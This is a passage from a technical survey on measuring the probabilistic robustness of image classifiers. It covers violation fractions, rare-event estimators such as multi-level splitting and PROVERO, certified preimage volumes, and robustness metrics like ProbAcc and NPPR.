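With 300 positive weights, the haze cancels out, and F falls only because the black pixels have less room to vary. A modest imbalance between positive and negative weights, in either direction, affects F far more. The worst-case radius changes little, rising from 0.0018 without pixel limits to between 0.0026 and 0.0032 with them, because an attacker leaves the unhelpful black pixels alone.

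Published methods use different conventions for pixel limits. Franceschi and colleagues define their noise on the whole ball and their classifier on all of space, so their theory has no pixel limits. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues define probabilistic robustness for any local distribution of perturbations, so their definition is compatible with all three conventions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the source of Cohen and colleagues' smoothing theorem, gives pseudocode that adds Gaussian noise and passes the result to the classifier without clipping. Clipping would preserve the theorem's guarantee, because the theorem holds for any classifier and clipping can count as the classifier's first step. Drawing noise only from the permitted range would invalidate the proof, because the noise distribution would depend on the image.

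### Enlarging the image

Suppose we enlarge the CIFAR-10 image in the running example from 32 to 224 pixels a side, replacing each pixel with a 7 by 7 block of identical copies. If the classifier first averages each block back to a single pixel, its labels for unperturbed images stay the same. If the noise is added after the enlargement, each average combines 49 independent errors, so the noise in each average has a seventh of the original standard deviation. For a box of the same radius, 8/255, D/σ rises from 2.76 to 19.3 and F falls from 0.29% to about 10⁻⁸³.

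For a box of fixed radius, F doesn't depend on the dimension as long as D, the length of the shortest step to the boundary, stays fixed. Here D grows sevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.35, because all 49 copies have to move to shift a block's average by the full amount. The worst-case radius of the box is still 0.0009, because an attacker can move every copy by that much. In an L2 ball of radius 1.004, which also gave 0.29% for the small image, F drops below 10⁻⁴²⁰⁰ because the per-coordinate spread shrinks while D grows.

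When someone enlarges small images for a network that expects large ones, the violation fraction therefore depends on whether they add the noise before or after enlarging. If this network averages as described, the fraction is 0.29% with noise added before enlarging and 10⁻⁸³ with noise added after, for the same picture and radius.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* uses the same averaging in a proof. It converts any smoothed classifier for small images into one for images with twice as many pixels per side, by doubling the noise and averaging 2 by 2 blocks. The averaging halves the noise again, so the predictions stay the same while the guaranteed L2 radius doubles. In the paper's example, a hummingbird in a photograph with noise of standard deviation 0.5 is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56. The box stays the same size, however, because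 its size is the L2 radius divided by √d, and √d also doubles when the image has four times as many coordinates.

A trained network does not have to average the pixels in each block. If it read one pixel per block and ignored the other 48, its F would stay at 0.29%. Worst-case attacks provide some evidence about what networks actually do. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made "big MNIST" images by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of copies. They prove that if every possible MNIST classifier is vulnerable to attacks of L2 size ε on some share of images, then every classifier for the enlarged images is vulnerable to attacks of L2 size bε on at least the same share. The converse also holds.

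Any classifier for large images can also label small ones by first enlarging each pixel into a b×b block, and a successful attack of L2 size ε on the small image then becomes one of size bε on the large image. A classifier for large images can also start by averaging each block, which shrinks every attack by at least a factor of b. An L2 size of bε on the large image is the same change per pixel as ε on the small one, so the best achievable defence, measured per pixel, doesn't depend on resolution. However, random noise of a fixed size per pixel can become practically harmless as resolution increases.

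In the experiments, networks with ordinary training were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits than on the originals. With adversarial training, the tolerated L2 perturbation roughly doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side and doubled again at 112, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the ordinary networks are weak because of their training rather than the dimension. They tested attacks rather than random noise, but the results suggest that the averaging example describes adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones.

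They also compared two problems of nearly equal dimension, MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 (3,136 coordinates) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the data, because neighbouring pixels in the enlarged digits are nearly identical, while those in photographs vary more.

### Rescaled colour channels

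Many networks first rescale an image by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. Suppose a network divides red by 0.20, green by 0.25 and blue by 0.30. A box of radius 8/255 in pixel values then has a half-width of 0.157 in red, 0.125 in green and 0.105 in blue after rescaling. F stays the same because rescaling multiplies the violating volume and the box's volume by the same factor.

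F changes if the analyst applies the radius after rescaling. A radius of 8/255 in the network's units lets red change by only 1.6/255 in pixel values, green by 2/255 and blue by 2.4/255. In the running example, this reduces F from 0.29% to less than 10⁻²⁷.

A larger radius can't fully correct the mismatch. If the analyst enlarges the box until green can change by 8/255, red can change by 6.4/255 and blue by 9.6/255. The variance of the movement towards a flat boundary is now

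(w₁²ε₁² + … + w_d²ε_d²)/3,

where εᵢ is the limit for coordinate i, so the direction of the boundary matters even when many pixels contribute. With D = 0.05, F is 0.03% if the boundary depends only on red values and 1.1% if it depends only on blue ones.

Radii measured after different preprocessing aren't comparable either. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* warns in an appendix that some of its CIFAR-10 radii can't be compared with the others, because the researchers used an earlier method's preprocessing to compare smoothing with that method. The same caution applies to the L2 radii from Li and colleagues, which are in rescaled units.

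### Seventeen values per coordinate

Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows up to 17 values per coordinate, the original and eight steps either way. If no pixel is near its limits, the box around a CIFAR-10 image contains 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, different images, and F can be defined as the fraction of these that violate the property. Under this definition, unlike the one based on volume, F = 0 means that no stored image in the box violates the property.

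Counting and measuring volume give different values of F. If all 17 values of a coordinate are equally likely, the two outermost values get full weight, which raises σ from 0.0181 to 0.0192. In the running example, F is then 0.46%. Drawing from the continuous box and rounding gives the outermost values half weight, and F is 0.30%, close to the 0.29% without rounding. The gap between counting and volume widens at small radii. At 2/255, each coordinate has only five values, and F is about 10⁻¹⁹ by counting but 10⁻²⁸ by volume.

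Storing pixel values in whole steps of 1/255 also restricts attackers. The worst-case radius in the running example is 0.23/255, and a box that small contains no stored image except the original. A stored image can first violate the property at radius 1/255, where changing 707 of the 3,072 values by one step each is enough.

Real networks tolerate much coarser steps than these, as the 3-bit (eight-level) photographs in the rounding experiment by Franceschi and colleagues showed. Their formula for the largest tolerable step, with a 1.5% chance of a changed label, is

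Δ ≈ 0.81 √d · r*,

where r* is the worst-case radius of the box. Eight levels correspond to a step of about 32/255 and rounding errors of up to 16/255. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the formula predicts that a worst-case radius of only 0.1/255 is enough to tolerate this. An attacker could change that image's label with a tenth of a grey level per value, while rounding errors 160 times as large would usually leave it alone.

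The experiment is only indirect evidence about F. Rounding produces one altered copy of each photograph, which amounts to a single draw from the box. Franceschi and colleagues also chose the levels to minimise the error and applied dithering, which makes coarse rounding less visible, so the errors may not have been exactly uniform.

Even a tiny fraction can mean an enormous number of images. If F were 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at radius 8/255, random sampling would in practice never find a failure, yet about 10³⁶⁸⁰ images in the box would be failures. Enlarging the running example's image to 224 by 224 makes failures practically impossible to sample, but their number rises from about 10³⁷⁷⁸ to more than 10¹⁸⁵¹⁰⁰ because the box contains so many more images.

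Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to estimate the number and share of violations around black-and-white MNIST digits of 10 by 10 pixels. For a network with one internal block of 100 units, an average of 561 images within two flipped pixels of a digit were violations (11.1%), compared with about 16.8 million images at exactly five flipped pixels (22.3%). The number of violations grew about 30,000-fold while their share doubled. NPAQ's settings guaranteed each count only to within a factor of 1.8, with 80% confidence, so the doubling is much less certain than the growth in number.

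## What can be said when the fraction is too small to sample?

A sample of N points drawn uniformly from a norm ball contains N·F violations on average. If F is far below 1/N, the sample will almost certainly contain none, so it will look the same whether F is 10⁻²⁰, 10⁻²⁰⁰ or zero. The radius at which violations first appear in an experiment therefore depends on the number of samples as well as on the network.

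### The sampling budget sets the radius

*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes that the number of draws needed to see a rare event once grows as 1 divided by its probability. In the running example, with D = 0.05, the flat law gives one expected violation in N draws at the radius ε where Φ(−√3 D/ε) = 1/N.

| Samples N | Radius with one expected violation | Radius with a 95% chance of a violation | Upper bound on F if no violation appears |
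|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5/255 | 11.7/255 | 3% |
| 10⁴ | 5.9/255 | 6.4/255 | 0.03% |
| 10⁶ | 4.6/255 | 4.9/255 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹⁰ | 3.5/255 | 3.6/255 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Even with ten billion samples, a violation is likely to appear only at a radius well above the worst-case radius of 0.23/255. With 100 samples per image, the number PRBench uses, that radius is about 9.5/255. Going from a million samples to ten billion lowers the radius needed by only a quarter. At 2/255, it would take 10²⁸ samples to expect a single violation, and at 0.25/255, just above the worst-case radius, the violation fraction F is below 10⁻²⁹⁰⁰.

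The last column follows from the chance that N independent samples all miss the violating set, which is (1 − F)ᴺ, or about e^(−NF). This chance falls to 5% when NF is 3, so after N samples without a violation, F is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The bound depends only on N, whatever the network, norm, dimension or radius. A million samples without a violation therefore give the same bound, 3 × 10⁻⁶, at radius 4/255 (F = 1.7 × 10⁻⁸), 2/255 (F ≈ 10⁻²⁸) and 0.2/255 (F = 0).

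### Absolute and relative error

An estimate of F from N samples has a standard deviation of √(F(1 − F)/N). It shrinks as F shrinks, so a poor estimate of a tiny fraction can look precise. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the error should be measured relative to the probability. Dividing the standard deviation by F gives a relative error of about 1/√(NF), so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed violations. In the running example, that takes about 35,000 samples at 8/255, six billion at 4/255 and 10³⁰ at 2/255.

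PROVERO, the sampling test by Baluta and colleagues, controls the absolute error instead, using a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test should return "yes" if F is at most θ and "no" if F exceeds θ + η. It gives no guarantee for fractions between θ and θ + η.

In one set of MNIST tests, the threshold θ was 0.0001, the margin η was 0.001 and δ was 0.01. A "yes" therefore supports only the claim that F is at most θ + η, or 0.11%. With these settings, the running example should get a "yes" up to radius 5.9/255 and a "no" above 7.2/255, and could get either in between.

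PROVERO saves samples by running easier tests first. If θ is 0.1 and F is 0.3, showing that F exceeds 0.25 is enough to justify a "no". In the paper's example, this takes 4,246 samples, while estimating F directly with η = 0.001 would take over 55 million. When F is close to θ, the number of samples can still grow as 1/η².

The number of samples doesn't depend on d, so the test works on large images. Baluta and colleagues ran it on five ImageNet networks, averaging roughly 650,000 to 750,000 samples per image at θ = η = 0.001. Fewer than 2% of those runs ended without an answer.

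PROVERO can't tell tiny fractions apart. With a margin of 0.001, it returns "yes" for F = 10⁻²⁰, F = 10⁻²⁰⁰ and F = 0. Separating the first two would require a margin below 10⁻²⁰, which takes about 10²¹ samples at 99% confidence by PROVERO's formula. In the running example, these two fractions occur at radii of 2.4/255 and 0.74/255, so PROVERO with a margin of 0.001 can't detect this threefold change in radius.

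### How multi-level splitting works

Webb and colleagues estimate tiny fractions by breaking one rare event into a series of common ones. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, uses the network's scores as well as its labels. The property function s(x) gives each point a violation score, which is negative while the label stays the same and rises as the network's output approaches a violation.

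With the settings from their main experiments, the procedure is:

1. Draw 10,000 points uniformly from the ball and compute their violation scores.
2. Set a level at the score that the top 10% of points reach. These points are the survivors, and the share to record is 0.1.
3. Discard the other points and refill the set to 10,000 by copying survivors at random.
4. Move each copy by a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each position depends only on the one before. Propose 1,000 small steps, and accept a step only if the new point is inside the ball and still reaches the level.
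5. Set the next level from the moved points and repeat. When the top 10% all have scores of at least zero, set the level to zero, record the share of points that reach it, and stop.

The estimate of F is the product of the recorded shares. A point can violate the property only if it passes every level, so F is the chance of reaching the first level, times the chance of reaching the second given the first, and so on. Without step 4, the refilled set would contain about ten copies of each survivor and no new information. After enough moves, the copies are spread almost uniformly over the part of the ball above the level.

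If the score in the running example rises steadily towards the boundary, each level is a plane parallel to the boundary. At radius 4/255, 10% of points move at least 0.012 towards the boundary, 1% move at least 0.021 and 0.1% at least 0.028. After seven levels, about 17% of the remaining points lie beyond the boundary at 0.05, so the violation fraction is 0.1⁷ × 0.17 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. At 2/255, splitting needs about 28 levels, or 280 million network evaluations, while plain sampling would need 10²⁸ draws to find one violation.

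If F is zero, the levels keep rising without reaching zero, so the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a minimum and report the fraction as zero. In their robust-training experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The running example reaches this fraction at a radius of about 1/255, which is still more than four times the worst-case radius.

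The estimate is unbiased if the score varies continuously and the points at every level are perfect samples, but a finite number of moves gives only approximate samples. The method also relies on using the score to move points towards violations. If the only violations lie in a small pocket surrounded by very low scores, the early levels may discard every point near it.

### Tests of splitting on real networks

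Webb and colleagues first used a network small enough for a formal verifier to settle every case. It has six inputs and classifies whether the paths of two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties, 172 can be violated, and the splitting method found violations for all of them. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed eight of the 172, even though it took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. Neither method reported a violation for the other 328.

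The image experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and boxes of various radii around ten test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the estimated fraction fell smoothly as the radius shrank. CIFAR-10 reached a given fraction at a smaller radius than MNIST and needed more moves per level for comparably accurate estimates.

Where violations were common enough to sample directly, the estimates closely matched those from five billion plain samples. For rarer violations, 30 repeated runs agreed closely, and the estimates stabilized as the number of moves increased. Both results support the estimates, but neither would reveal a group of violations that every run missed. The method also agreed with plain sampling on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, while using only 300 points at a time.

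In the robust-training run on MNIST described earlier, the fall at radius 0.2 and the later rise at 0.3 are trends in the median over 50 test images, but individual images varied widely. At the end of training, one was still not robust even at radius 0.1, where training was meant to make it robust.

The training method can also prove that some images have no violations. The share of images with such a proof is a lower limit on the share that have no violations, and the share with a violation fraction below e⁻²⁵⁰ serves as an upper limit. At radii 0.2 and 0.3, the proofs needed more memory than the graphics card had, so only splitting could show the change at 0.3.

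If a network failed everywhere in the MNIST box of radius 0.1 and nowhere else, its violation fraction F at radius 0.2 would be only about 10⁻²³⁶. Even a perfect splitting run at that radius would return zero.

### Later estimators

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test with a known error rate. The method can use as few as two points. Each step removes the point with the lowest violation score, copies a surviving point, and moves the copy at random while keeping its score above the removed point's. If the lowest score is still negative after a preset number of steps, the test's result is that F is below a chosen critical level.

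If every replacement is a perfect independent sample, the number of steps needed to reach the violating set follows a Poisson distribution with mean −n ln F, where n is the number of points. The preset number of steps is calculated from this distribution and is 167 for two points, a critical level of 10⁻³⁰ and a 1% chance of wrongly passing a network at that level. With 40 moves per step, this takes about 6,700 network evaluations. Plain sampling would need almost 5 × 10³⁰ draws without a violation to support the same conclusion. The number of evaluations grows with the logarithm of 1/F for splitting, but with 1/F itself for plain sampling.

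Two points are enough for the test but not for a good estimate. Each step halves the estimate, and a true fraction of 10⁻³⁰ takes about 138 steps, so a typical estimate would be around 10⁻⁴². The average over many runs would be correct, but only because of rare runs with much higher estimates.

On MNIST, Tit and colleagues compared their test with DeepPoly, a formal verifier that can prove robustness but often fails to do so for robust images. They used boxes and a critical level of 10⁻³⁵.

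| Radius | Images that passed the test for F < 10⁻³⁵ | Images that DeepPoly proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 99% | 82% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 62% |
| 0.06 | 93% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 22% |

The data can't distinguish images that passed without a proof because they have no violations from those whose violations may be too rare for the test to find. On ImageNet, with a critical level of 10⁻¹⁵, the share of images that passed for ResNet50 fell from 81% at radius 0.02 to 59% at 0.06. The test used only about 1,200 to 1,500 network evaluations per image.

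The method made nine mistakes on the ACAS Xu aircraft benchmark, passing properties that a complete verifier had found to be false. Tit and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the critical level of 10⁻⁵⁰ being too high. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, though, so a box-shaped pocket of violations with 10⁻⁵⁰ of the region's volume would have sides only 10⁻¹⁰ as long as the region's. The moving points may instead have missed violations that filled more than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the region. The guarantee on the error rate assumes independent replacements, which a finite number of moves only approximates.

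Both teams suggested using the network's gradients to choose better moves, and *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) introduces an estimator that uses them. Bai and colleagues use importance sampling instead, which draws points from a distribution that produces more violations and reweights them to correct for the change. For Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, they would move the centre of the noise to the nearest violating point, so that about half the samples violate the property.

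A boundary with several separate or bent parts needs several such centres. If there are too few, an occasional violation far from all of them can get an enormous weight and ruin the estimate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) reports that the number of centres is "huge" even for an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons.

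Any of these estimators is difficult to check when the fraction is too small to measure by plain sampling. *SCARCE* (2026), a method tested on MNIST, takes its true values from a million plain samples per image. That gives a relative error of 10% at F = 10⁻⁴, but no useful reference value far below 10⁻⁶.

### Certified volumes

A verifier can also prove that part of the ball is free of violations. PREMAP, by Zhang and colleagues, finds a linear function of the input that never exceeds the network's margin for the required label, so the network must give that label wherever the function is positive. If this safe region is too small, PREMAP splits the problem according to whether a chosen ReLU unit is on or off, which allows tighter linear functions. The safe regions are the polytopes of PREMAP's inner approximation, and F is at most the fraction of the ball outside them.

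For an MNIST image and a network with six layers of 100 units, Zhang and colleagues aimed to cover at least 75% of the inputs that satisfy the property.

| Box radius | Polytopes | Share of satisfying inputs covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 seconds |
| 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 seconds |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 seconds |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 seconds |

These results are impressive because the box of radius 0.07 has about 10⁵² times the volume of the box of radius 0.06. But 75% coverage shows only that F is at most about 25%, even if almost the whole box satisfies the property. A hundred samples with no violations would support a bound of 3%, though with 95% confidence instead of a proof.

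The proof behind the certified result covers every point in the polytopes, but Zhang and colleagues estimate the polytopes' volume by sampling, and describe one result of 100% coverage as correct "up to sampling error". If N sampled points all lie inside the polytopes, the uncovered share could still be about 3/N. So unless the verifier proves that the polytopes fill the box, this method has the same detection limit as plain sampling.

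*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which extends the approach to convolutional networks and adds confidence intervals for the volumes. It computes the intervals by repeatedly resampling the points it has already drawn. With 2,000 points, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide. The intervals are useful for ordinary fractions but not for tiny ones, because if every point is covered, every resample gives 100% and the interval has zero width.

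In their image experiments, Björklund and colleagues vary only a small patch, from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, of a 32 by 32 image. With three colour values per pixel, that is 27 to 108 coordinates instead of 3,072, although each can vary over its full range. On traffic signs, PREMAP2 reached its target of 90% coverage within ten minutes in 85% of cases with a fully connected network and 70% with a convolutional one. The original PREMAP did so in 50% and 36% of cases, and ProbSpec, which splits the input region instead of the ReLU units, in 29% and 13%.

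*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such limits. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Instead of solving it exactly, the paper's method uses randomised decision trees to propose regions where the property holds, then resamples to refine them. The method gives statistical guarantees on how much of each region satisfies the property and how much of the satisfying set the regions cover.

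In principle, a verifier's linear function can give a proved bound on a tiny fraction without any sampling. Violations can lie only on the far side of the plane where the function is zero. If the image is on the safe side of that plane, at distance D′, the inequality from Keith Ball's notes shows that F in a box is at most

2 exp(−3D′²/(2ε²)).

With D′ = 0.05, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at radius 4/255 and 7 × 10⁻²⁷ at 2/255. It is hard to find a linear function that is close enough to the network over the whole box. For a deep network, D′ can be much smaller than the true boundary distance D. If the linear function is negative at the original image, this argument gives no bound.

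## Which measures stay comparable when the radius or norm changes?

In the running example, with the image and network fixed, increasing the box radius from 4/255 to 8/255 multiplies the violation fraction by about 170,000. Replacing the larger box with an L2 ball of radius 0.5 brings the fraction below its value for the smaller box. A measure for comparing networks should either not depend on the radius and norm or change predictably with them.

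### The whole curve

One remedy is to report F at many radii. The curve needs a logarithmic vertical axis, because on an ordinary one the running example's fractions at 2/255 (10⁻²⁸), 4/255 (1.7 × 10⁻⁸) and 8/255 (0.29%) all look like zero. For a flat boundary, small fractions follow

ln F ≈ −3D²/(2ε²) − ln(√(2π) · D/σ).

The plot of ln F against 1/ε² is therefore nearly a straight line, with a slope close to −3D²/2. The slope gives the boundary distance D, and a bend suggests that the boundary isn't flat. If many pixels contribute to the boundary, the curves for the box and the L2 ball coincide when plotted against σ instead of ε.

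Two networks' error curves can also cross, which measurements at a single radius would not show. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, trained MNIST networks on uniform box noise of radius 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and plotted their average error under noise of radius 0.001 to 0.7. Training on stronger noise reduced error under strong noise, often by more than a factor of ten, but made the networks less accurate on clean images.

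Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue the same for worst-case attacks. They recommend robustness curves, which plot the share of images with a failure within each radius, because comparing classifiers at one radius misses important differences. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) introduced these curves to make the analysis less dependent on the choice of radius and norm. A curve removes the choice of radius, but its shape can still depend on the norm.

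Sampling limits what a curve can show: with 100 samples per image, everything below about 1% is missing.

### The radius at a set fraction

Franceschi and colleagues take the reverse approach, fixing the fraction and reporting the radius at which F reaches it. In the running example, F reaches 0.1% at 7.1/255, 1% at 9.5/255 and 10% at 17.2/255. Raising the fraction a hundredfold increases the radius by a factor of only 2.4, and a fraction of 1% takes few samples to estimate.

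This radius still depends on the norm. F equals 1% at a radius of 9.5/255 in the box but 1.19 in the L2 ball. Reporting the per-coordinate spread instead gives σ = 0.0215 in both. The weakness of this measure is that F can fall as the radius grows, so F may equal 1% at several radii or at none.

### Solving for an effective distance

Inverting the flat law gives D = −σ Φ⁻¹(F), which converts a measured fraction into a distance. For a real network, this is an effective distance, which is how far away a flat boundary would have to be to produce the measured fraction. The table applies the formula to the running example and to a boundary that depends on a single pixel value and lies at the same distance.

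| Ball | F, boundary spread over all coordinates | Effective distance | F, boundary depends on one coordinate | Effective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 4/255 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.050 | 0 | undefined |
| Box, 8/255 | 0.29% | 0.050 | 0 | undefined |
| Box, 16/255 | 8.4% | 0.050 | 10.2% | 0.046 |
| Box, 32/255 | 25% | 0.050 | 30.1% | 0.038 |
| L2 ball, 0.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.050 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.050 |

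For the spread-out boundary, the conversion gives 0.050 for every ball, even though the violation fractions differ by a factor of more than ten million. For the one-pixel boundary, it works in the L2 ball but not in the box, where the movement towards the boundary isn't normally distributed.

The conversion also reduces sampling error. At radius 8/255 in the running example, a 10% error in F changes the effective distance by about 1.2%. If no sample fails, the conversion gives a lower bound on the effective distance. At 8/255, the 95% confidence bound is 0.034 after a hundred samples and 0.082 after a million.

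For Gaussian noise, the formula gives an upper limit on distance even if the boundary isn't flat. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if a share F of noisy copies fail, and F is below 50%, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest failure is at most −σΦ⁻¹(F). A flat boundary attains this maximum. The limit applies only to the noisy copies, not to the original image. To test how close real networks come to the maximum, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and used PGD to search for the failure nearest to each copy. The median distances were close to the maximum for all five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

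They also found an exception to the usual link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise. An effective distance computed from noise would not have shown this improvement.

### Why averages over images break the conversion

Many papers publish only the average fraction over a test set. PRBench (Zhang and colleagues), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, reports such averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The table converts these averages into effective distances, with the smallest radius, printed as 0.03, taken as 8/255. If that radius were exactly 0.03, the distances in the first row would be 0.034 and 0.046.

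| Box radius | Average F, standard training | Effective distance | Average F, adversarial training | Effective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.4% | 0.036 | 0.4% | 0.049 |
| 0.08 | 23.8% | 0.033 | 2.1% | 0.094 |
| 0.10 | 38.4% | 0.017 | 3.4% | 0.105 |
| 0.12 | 52.9% | −0.005 | 5.2% | 0.113 |

Neither network has a stable effective distance. For the adversarially trained network, averaging over images could by itself explain why the effective distance rises. Suppose 90% of images have a flat boundary at distance 0.10 and the other 10% have one at 0.02. At radius 8/255, nearly all the failures come from that 10%, the average fraction is 1.3%, and the formula gives an effective distance of 0.040. At radius 0.12, the other images fail too, the average is 10.6%, and the formula gives 0.087. Wang, Webb and Rainforth also observe that a small group of fragile images usually dominates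 the average.

Averaging over flat boundaries can only make the effective distance rise with the radius, so it can't explain why that distance falls for the standard network. A correctly classified image lies on the correct side of its boundary, so if every boundary were flat, neither a single image's fraction nor the average could exceed 50%. An average of 52.9% means that some boundaries curve towards the image or lie on several sides of it, unless clipping at the pixel limits has shifted the noise. For example, two parallel boundaries on opposite sides of an image, each at distance D, give F = 2Φ(−D/σ), which exceeds 50% once σ is large enough.

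The conversion therefore has to be done separately for each image before reporting the median or full distribution of distances. This requires more samples per image than estimating an average does. At radius 0.03, about 90% of the standard network's images and 98% of the adversarially trained network's images had at most one failure in PRBench's 100 samples, which is too few failures to locate a boundary.

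### Counting images below a tolerance

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) reports ProbAcc(ρ), the share of images on which at most a fraction ρ of perturbations cause an error. Each image counts only as a pass or a fail, so a few very fragile images can't dominate the measure. The CIFAR-10 results use uniform noise in a box of radius 8/255. The third row is the paper's own training method, which concentrates on the worst share of random perturbations.

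| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | ProbAcc(10%) | ProbAcc(5%) | ProbAcc(1%) | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 84.2% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Standard training beats adversarial training at a tolerance of 5% but loses to it at 1%, so a ranking can depend on the tolerance as well as the radius.

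The scores also depend on which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues object that the code behind these results includes images that the network misclassifies even without noise. Including them makes the score reflect accuracy as well as robustness. PRBench excludes them, and adversarial training then scores higher at every tolerance, with 98.0% against 89.8% at 1%. Small samples make both versions of the score less reliable. An image whose true violation fraction is 2% has a 40% chance of producing at most one failure in 100 samples and passing the 1% test.

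Under the flat law, an image passes at tolerance ρ if its effective distance is at least −σΦ⁻¹(ρ). A larger radius can therefore offset a looser tolerance. For example, a tolerance of 1% at radius 8/255 is as strict as 10% at 14.5/255. Results at different radii and tolerances all describe the same distribution of effective distances.

The norm affects the theory behind this measure. Robey and colleagues prove that for two normally distributed classes, tolerating any positive ρ makes the extra error from demanding robustness shrink as 1/√d, while at ρ = 0 it doesn't vanish. Their proof uses an L2 ball of fixed radius, in which σ shrinks as the dimension d grows. In a box of fixed radius, σ stays at ε/√3, so by the flat law the extra error wouldn't vanish for small positive ρ either.

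### Distributions of worst-case radii

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measure robustness without fixing a radius. For each image, they use a verifier to find the largest box in which the label provably stays correct, then report how the radii of these boxes are distributed over the test set. They argue that the usual measure, the share of images with no failure at a preset radius, requires someone to know what radius is acceptable and doesn't show how much perturbation each image tolerates. Two networks can score the same even if most images tolerate perturbations slightly larger than the preset radius in one and much larger in the other.

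The search tests several radii in parallel because some verification runs take much longer than others or never finish. Binary search is valid here, unlike for F, because a ball that contains a failure still contains it when the radius increases.

In a statistical test, the radii for 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit this pattern. For some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, verification required too much computation to give precise distributions.

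*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, reduces the distribution to one number, the radius that all but a chosen share (such as 5%) of images tolerate. They prefer this to the average worst-case radius, which outliers can distort. In their experiments, reliably identifying the more robust of two networks took about 200 images, or 100 if the method assumed a log-normal distribution.

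These measures avoid the choice of radius but depend heavily on the norm. Both papers use boxes in their experiments. With D fixed at 0.05, the worst-case radius of the box ranges from 0.23/255 to 12.75/255, depending on the boundary's orientation. A distribution of box radii therefore mixes the boundaries' distance with their orientation. It also does not measure how common failures are beyond the worst-case radius.

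### The worst distribution in a permitted family

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR), from Wang and colleagues, removes a different choice, the uniform distribution itself. For a family P of permitted distributions on the ball,

NPPR = inf over ω in P of Pr(the label is correct after a perturbation drawn from ω).

The highest violation probability in the family is therefore 1 − NPPR. If the family includes the uniform distribution, NPPR can't exceed ordinary probabilistic robustness. It also can't fall below worst-case robustness, which is 0 if the ball contains any failure and 1 otherwise. If every distribution allowed in a small ball is also allowed in a larger one, NPPR can't rise as the radius grows, whereas F can rise or fall.

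Searching every distribution is impossible, so Wang and colleagues search Gaussian mixtures, which combine several bell-shaped clusters of perturbations. In the most flexible version, a small network sets the clusters' weights, centres and spreads from the classifier's internal features and the image's label. The method draws a perturbation from the mixture in 128 or 256 dimensions, enlarges it to the size of the image by smooth interpolation and squeezes it into the box. Training adjusts the mixture to lower the correct label's score relative to the highest-scoring wrong label. The method then samples perturbations of new images from the fixed mixture and counts errors.

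The table gives the resulting violation rates for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using mixtures of seven clusters and only correctly classified images.

| Perturbations | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the box | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Mixture, the same for every image | 2.5% | 8.9% | 26.8% |
| Mixture depends on the label | 4.4% | 13.5% | 35.1% |
| Mixture depends on the image | 1.3% | 5.0% | 15.8% |
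| Mixture depends on both | 3.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| PGD attack | 65.1% | 93.7% | 99.95% |

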